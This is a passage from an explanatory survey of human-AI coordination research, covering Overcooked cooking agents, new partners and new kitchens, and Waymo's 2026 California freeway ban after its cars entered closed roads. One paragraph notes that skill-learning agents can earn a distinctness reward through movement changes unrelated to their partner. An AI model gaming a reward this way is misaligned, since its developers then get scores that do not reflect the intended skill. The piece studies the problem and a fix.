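Carroll's team recorded people playing together, about 16 recordings per kitchen, and trained one imitation network on each half of the recordings. The first network served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a person in the tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in. An agent trained alongside the first network did much better with the stand-in. The pattern was similar with real people, though weaker.

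The imitation network predicted real people's actions poorly but was still a useful training partner, perhaps because the agent had to cope with suboptimal moves. A planner that relied directly on such a network could do very badly, because the two cooks got stuck whenever the network's predictions were wrong.

Even the agent trained on human data was fragile. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a person plays with the 2019 agents in Cramped Room and leaves plates on several counters, the agents stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although they can do every step needed to make another soup. The kitchen is familiar, but this state rarely came up in training.

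### New partners in a familiar kitchen

*Zero-shot coordination* means working with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. The easiest test to run is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Most researchers have tried to improve cross-play results by training agents with a wider range of partners, which is the same approach as training them in a wider range of places to prepare them for unfamiliar ones.

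*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent, CoMeDi, to handle several conventions. In a test with 25 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. The convention found by ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

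Training partners that cook efficiently in many different ways still don't represent people with other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, although this takes many extra moves. An agent whose training partners all made onion soup disrupts this player's plan.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a cheap way to create more varied partners. In May 2026 they proposed penalising a training partner for entering a particular state of the game, such as one in which it stands in a certain part of the kitchen. With $R$ for the ordinary reward, $s'$ for the next state, $\tilde S$ for the blocked states and $\alpha$ for the size of the penalty, the partner's reward becomes

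$$\tilde R = R - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in \tilde S]$$

The partner still has to deliver soup, so it learns a sensible route around the blocked state. Blocking a different state produces a partner with a different route. In practice, the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state, and the program gradually stops blocking states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, and never learns which state is blocked.

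The table compares the average scores of four methods in two kitchens (higher is better). FCP trains with a population of self-play agents that includes earlier, less skilled versions of each. CEC trains by self-play in a large number of generated kitchens.

| Method | Counter Circuit, own copy | Counter Circuit, new partner | Coordination Ring, own copy | Coordination Ring, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
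| Plain self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| CEC | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

FCP's score does not drop with new partners, but it was not especially high to begin with. State blocking's score drops somewhat in the Counter Circuit kitchen but is still the highest there. Without the blocked partners, its score with new partners in that kitchen fell from 168 to 38, close to the score of plain self-play.

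The difference was even larger in a task where four agents must each go to a different destination out of four. They can divide the destinations in 24 ways, and agents from separate training runs rarely settle on the same one. Agents trained with plain self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with new partners, while those trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957.

In cross-play, though, the new partner was trained by the same method and differs only in its random starting point. Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play 60-second games in all five kitchens. State blocking had the highest score in each kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery. But the agents had trained in those kitchens, and the team tuned the method's settings for each environment, which a robot's developers could not do for every home.

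Cooperative agents can learn shortcuts too. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) examine agents that build up a set of reusable skills. A common training method rewards an agent for making its skills easy to tell apart, but the agent can earn this reward through small changes in its own movements that have nothing to do with its partner. Their method instead rewards skills that look alike across partners who behave similarly. It outperformed earlier methods with new AI partners and with imitations of human players, again in familiar kitchens.

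### Working out what kind of partner this is

An agent can also try to identify its partner's style during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025) introduced TALENTS, which learns from recorded games between AI agents. A network summarises each player's style in a few numbers, and a clustering program sorts these summaries into $K$ types. The agent then learns a suitable response to each type.

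In a new game, TALENTS keeps a weight $w_c$ for each type $c$ and updates it after every action $a$ that the partner takes in situation $o$:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\; p(a \mid c, o)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the first step is Bayes' rule, the same calculation that inverse planning uses to infer goals. The second step gives a little weight back to every type, so none is ever ruled out.

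This second step matters when people change their approach. Suppose one type of partner fetches onions and another serves soup, and each action is twice as likely under the matching type as under the other. After seeing 20 onion-fetching actions, an agent using Bayes' rule alone favours the first type by about a million to one. If the partner then switches to serving, the agent must see 21 serving actions before it favours the second type. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs only three. In an experiment that replaced the partner halfway through the game, a version without the second step did worse in the second half.

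In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored higher than two alternatives that also trained with varied partners. It did less well with AI partners in Forced Coordination, where a simpler agent beat it. According to the paper, TALENTS can only generalise to teammates who behave similarly to those in its training data. An inverse planner has the same weakness when the true goal is missing from its list of possible goals.

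The paper also guarantees that, with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than if it had responded to the most similar known type. However, the update measures similarity by how well each type predicts the partner's actions. The tomato cook moves between ingredients, pots and plates much like an onion cook, so the closest type could predict most of its steps and still lead the agent to bring onions.

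### New partners in new kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied partners and environments together in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). The table shows which combinations the studies have tested.

| | Familiar environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | Self-play scores in Carroll and colleagues and Kang and colleagues | Foraging task with new goal positions in Zhang and colleagues |
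| **New partner** | Cross-play or human tests of CoMeDi, state blocking, TALENTS and partner-aware skills | Foraging task, 100 generated kitchens, and 73 people in two standard kitchens in Zhang and colleagues |

Their method, CECP, has two training stages. In the first, several agents each learn by self-play in thousands of generated kitchens, which differ in the positions of the onions, pots and delivery points. The program saves early, middle and late versions of each agent, so that the collection includes beginners as well as experts. In the second stage, a new agent learns to cook with six of these agents and their earlier versions. With $S$ for the team's score, $\pi_c$ for the new agent, $\pi_p$ for its partner and $m$ for the kitchen, training maximises

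$$J(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\bigl[S(\pi_c, \pi_p; m)\bigr]$$

The agent is also trained to predict the next state of the game from the history and its own next action. It can't do this well without predicting what its partner is about to do. When the team removed this task from training, cross-play scores clearly fell.

A simple foraging task separates the effects of new partners and new places. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Plain self-play failed when the goals moved, and so did FCP, even though it trains with many partners. CEC, which trains in many places, coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners because its training had not prepared it for their conventions. When both partners and positions were new, CEC scored about half as much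 as CECP.

Zhang and colleagues kept the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of CECP's training, while most of the agents it was compared with had trained in the kitchen used for the test. CECP still had the highest average cross-play score. In 100 further generated kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and CECP again did better than CEC.

The 73 human players each spent 200 time steps with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored highest, and players rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can work with a stranger in a place it hasn't trained in. It covers only two kitchens, because the tests in the 100 generated kitchens used AI partners instead of people.

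CECP's success probably doesn't come from unusually varied partners. The team measured how much the training partners disagreed about what to do in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means they always act alike. The average was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. CECP's partners were the least varied of all in Coordination Ring, yet CECP did best with people there. Varied kitchens, the prediction task and the much wider experience they provide are more likely explanations, though the human study doesn't separate their effects.

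CECP also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, two pots are partly full and the agent is holding an onion. With a well-trained partner, it uses the nearer pot because it can rely on the partner to bring the last onion. With a beginner, it uses the pot that needs only one more, so that at least one soup gets made. Its internal estimate of a person's skill loosely matched people's reported experience, but Zhang and colleagues found that the estimate captures a broad level of skill more than what a particular partner is trying to do.

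The new kitchens also differ only in their starting arrangement, with the same ingredients, rules and rewards throughout. A person who wants tomato soup would still be outside the training data, as would a kitchen where the stove works differently. The result is therefore similar to the one from LongComp, where predictors lost little accuracy on new combinations of familiar contexts.

### Driverless cars at a closed road

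A robotaxi encounters strangers all day, mostly on roads where its operator has already tested it. Road works and police operations can suddenly make those roads unfamiliar. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers both driverless testing and passenger service, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

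The DMV cited two incidents, which *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

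Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into closed work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It worked on how the cars handle construction zones and began to restore freeway rides on 29 July, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports. The DMV concluded in November that these measures had not stopped the cars from entering closed work zones.

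Waymo also prepared extensively before the original launch, and worked out procedures for freeway driving with the California Highway Patrol. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes millions of miles of tests on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, with synthetic scenes that varied the behaviour of other road users. Supporters of broad data recommend this kind of targeted data collection, but it didn't prevent either kind of failure.

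The public accounts don't show which part of the software failed. A car might enter a closure because it missed a sign or relied on an old map, without misjudging any person. The traffic break is closer to the problem of reading intentions. Even if a predictor forecast a patrol car's path to the centimetre, the robotaxi could still find a gap and pass safely. To behave properly, it has to infer that the officers want traffic to stay behind them.

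### A good average and a bad failure

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the reduction was even larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

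A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The two percentages are based on different kinds of crash. Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

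A hypothetical example shows how little a rare failure affects such an average. Suppose a car meets a traffic break once in a million miles, handles it wrongly every time, and injures somebody one time in 50. Over 271 million miles, this would add about five injury crashes to the 185. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 81.5%.

Failures that hurt nobody don't appear in the injury figures. Sometimes nobody is hurt because another person makes up for the car's mistake, as the officer on Interstate 280 did. People will have to do this more often as driverless cars become more common.

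A driverless car can also have a low crash rate without understanding people well. It is never drunk or distracted, and if it yields to everybody, it will hit very few pedestrians even if it can't tell which of them intend to cross. The large gap for pedestrians and cyclists could therefore reflect good prediction, caution or both.

Caution helps only if the system recognises when it is needed. In May, a passenger posted that a Waymo car had sped up "to highway speeds through construction trucks" on a closed road while police chased it, according to SFist (2026). This is one person's account, but it suggests that a usually careful car can stop driving carefully when it misreads the situation. Shift detectors are supposed to catch such cases, but those tested so far miss many.

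Limited operating areas help as well. A map from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows where Waymo may carry passengers in Northern California, including an extension the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. Before Waymo suspended freeway driving, it allowed it in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). When the cars have trouble on one type of road, the company can withdraw them from it, and later crash figures will come only from the remaining roads. This is a sensible way to run a service, but it means the average describes places the company considered its cars ready for.

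Remote staff also help the cars, and crash totals don't show how often. No one can therefore tell how much of the 82% comes from prediction, caution, remote help or the choice of roads. Waymo could learn more by comparing crash rates and requests for help in a city's first months of service with those a year later. If the cars did much worse at first, that would suggest that unfamiliar streets and people still cause trouble, although software improvements could also explain the difference.

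### Adapting, asking, signalling and keeping options open

Researchers have tested adaptation more thoroughly than any other way of accommodating unfamiliar people. TALENTS and CECP both adapt to their partner, and both did well with people they had not encountered before. But each person played alone with one agent for a few minutes, and the two shared a goal. A car on a street encounters many people at once, who have their own destinations and may be gone within seconds. Even with only four types of person, ten people could form about a million combinations, and the car would have little time to work out each person's type.

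Asking people what they want would often be simpler than guessing. A person who wants tomato soup could say so, but the cooking agents can't ask. Agents that can communicate may still do it badly, as the language-model agents in EnactToM did.

Under California rules from April 2026, emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars, Sierra Daily News reports. They can also electronically ask a company to direct its cars out of the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The cars then don't have to infer that the area is closed. This should work better for a fire or a long closure than for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over before the message has any effect.

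The machine can also signal what it is about to do, so that the person does some of the adapting. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) tested this in Overcooked by showing the human player a forecast of the AI cook's next moves as a row of arrows. Two arrows to the right and one up, for example, might mean that the AI cook was heading for the top-left pot. An AI agent's behaviour should be easier to forecast than a stranger's, because its developers can record as much of it as they like. But on a street full of people, some may not notice the signal or know what it means, and others may take advantage of it.

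The last aid is to prefer reversible moves. The contingency planner described earlier improved driving by delaying its commitment to one plan, but it was tested only among recorded road users. It is therefore unclear how people would respond to the delay, and they might take the car's hesitation as an invitation to go first.

In the kitchen, an agent can pick up an onion it has left on the counter but can't take one out of the soup. Suppose that adding the onion straight away saves 5 seconds if the person wants onion soup and wastes 30 seconds if not. With probability $p$ that the person wants onion soup, the agent should add it only if

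$$5p > 30(1-p), \qquad \text{so } p > \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

An agent that is 60% sure should leave the onion on the counter and see what the person does next. This rule depends on well-calibrated probabilities, which the predictors at the German roundabouts did not provide. Developers could compensate by setting a higher threshold, but the agent would then spend more time waiting. None of the cooking studies measured how much waiting people will tolerate from a helper.
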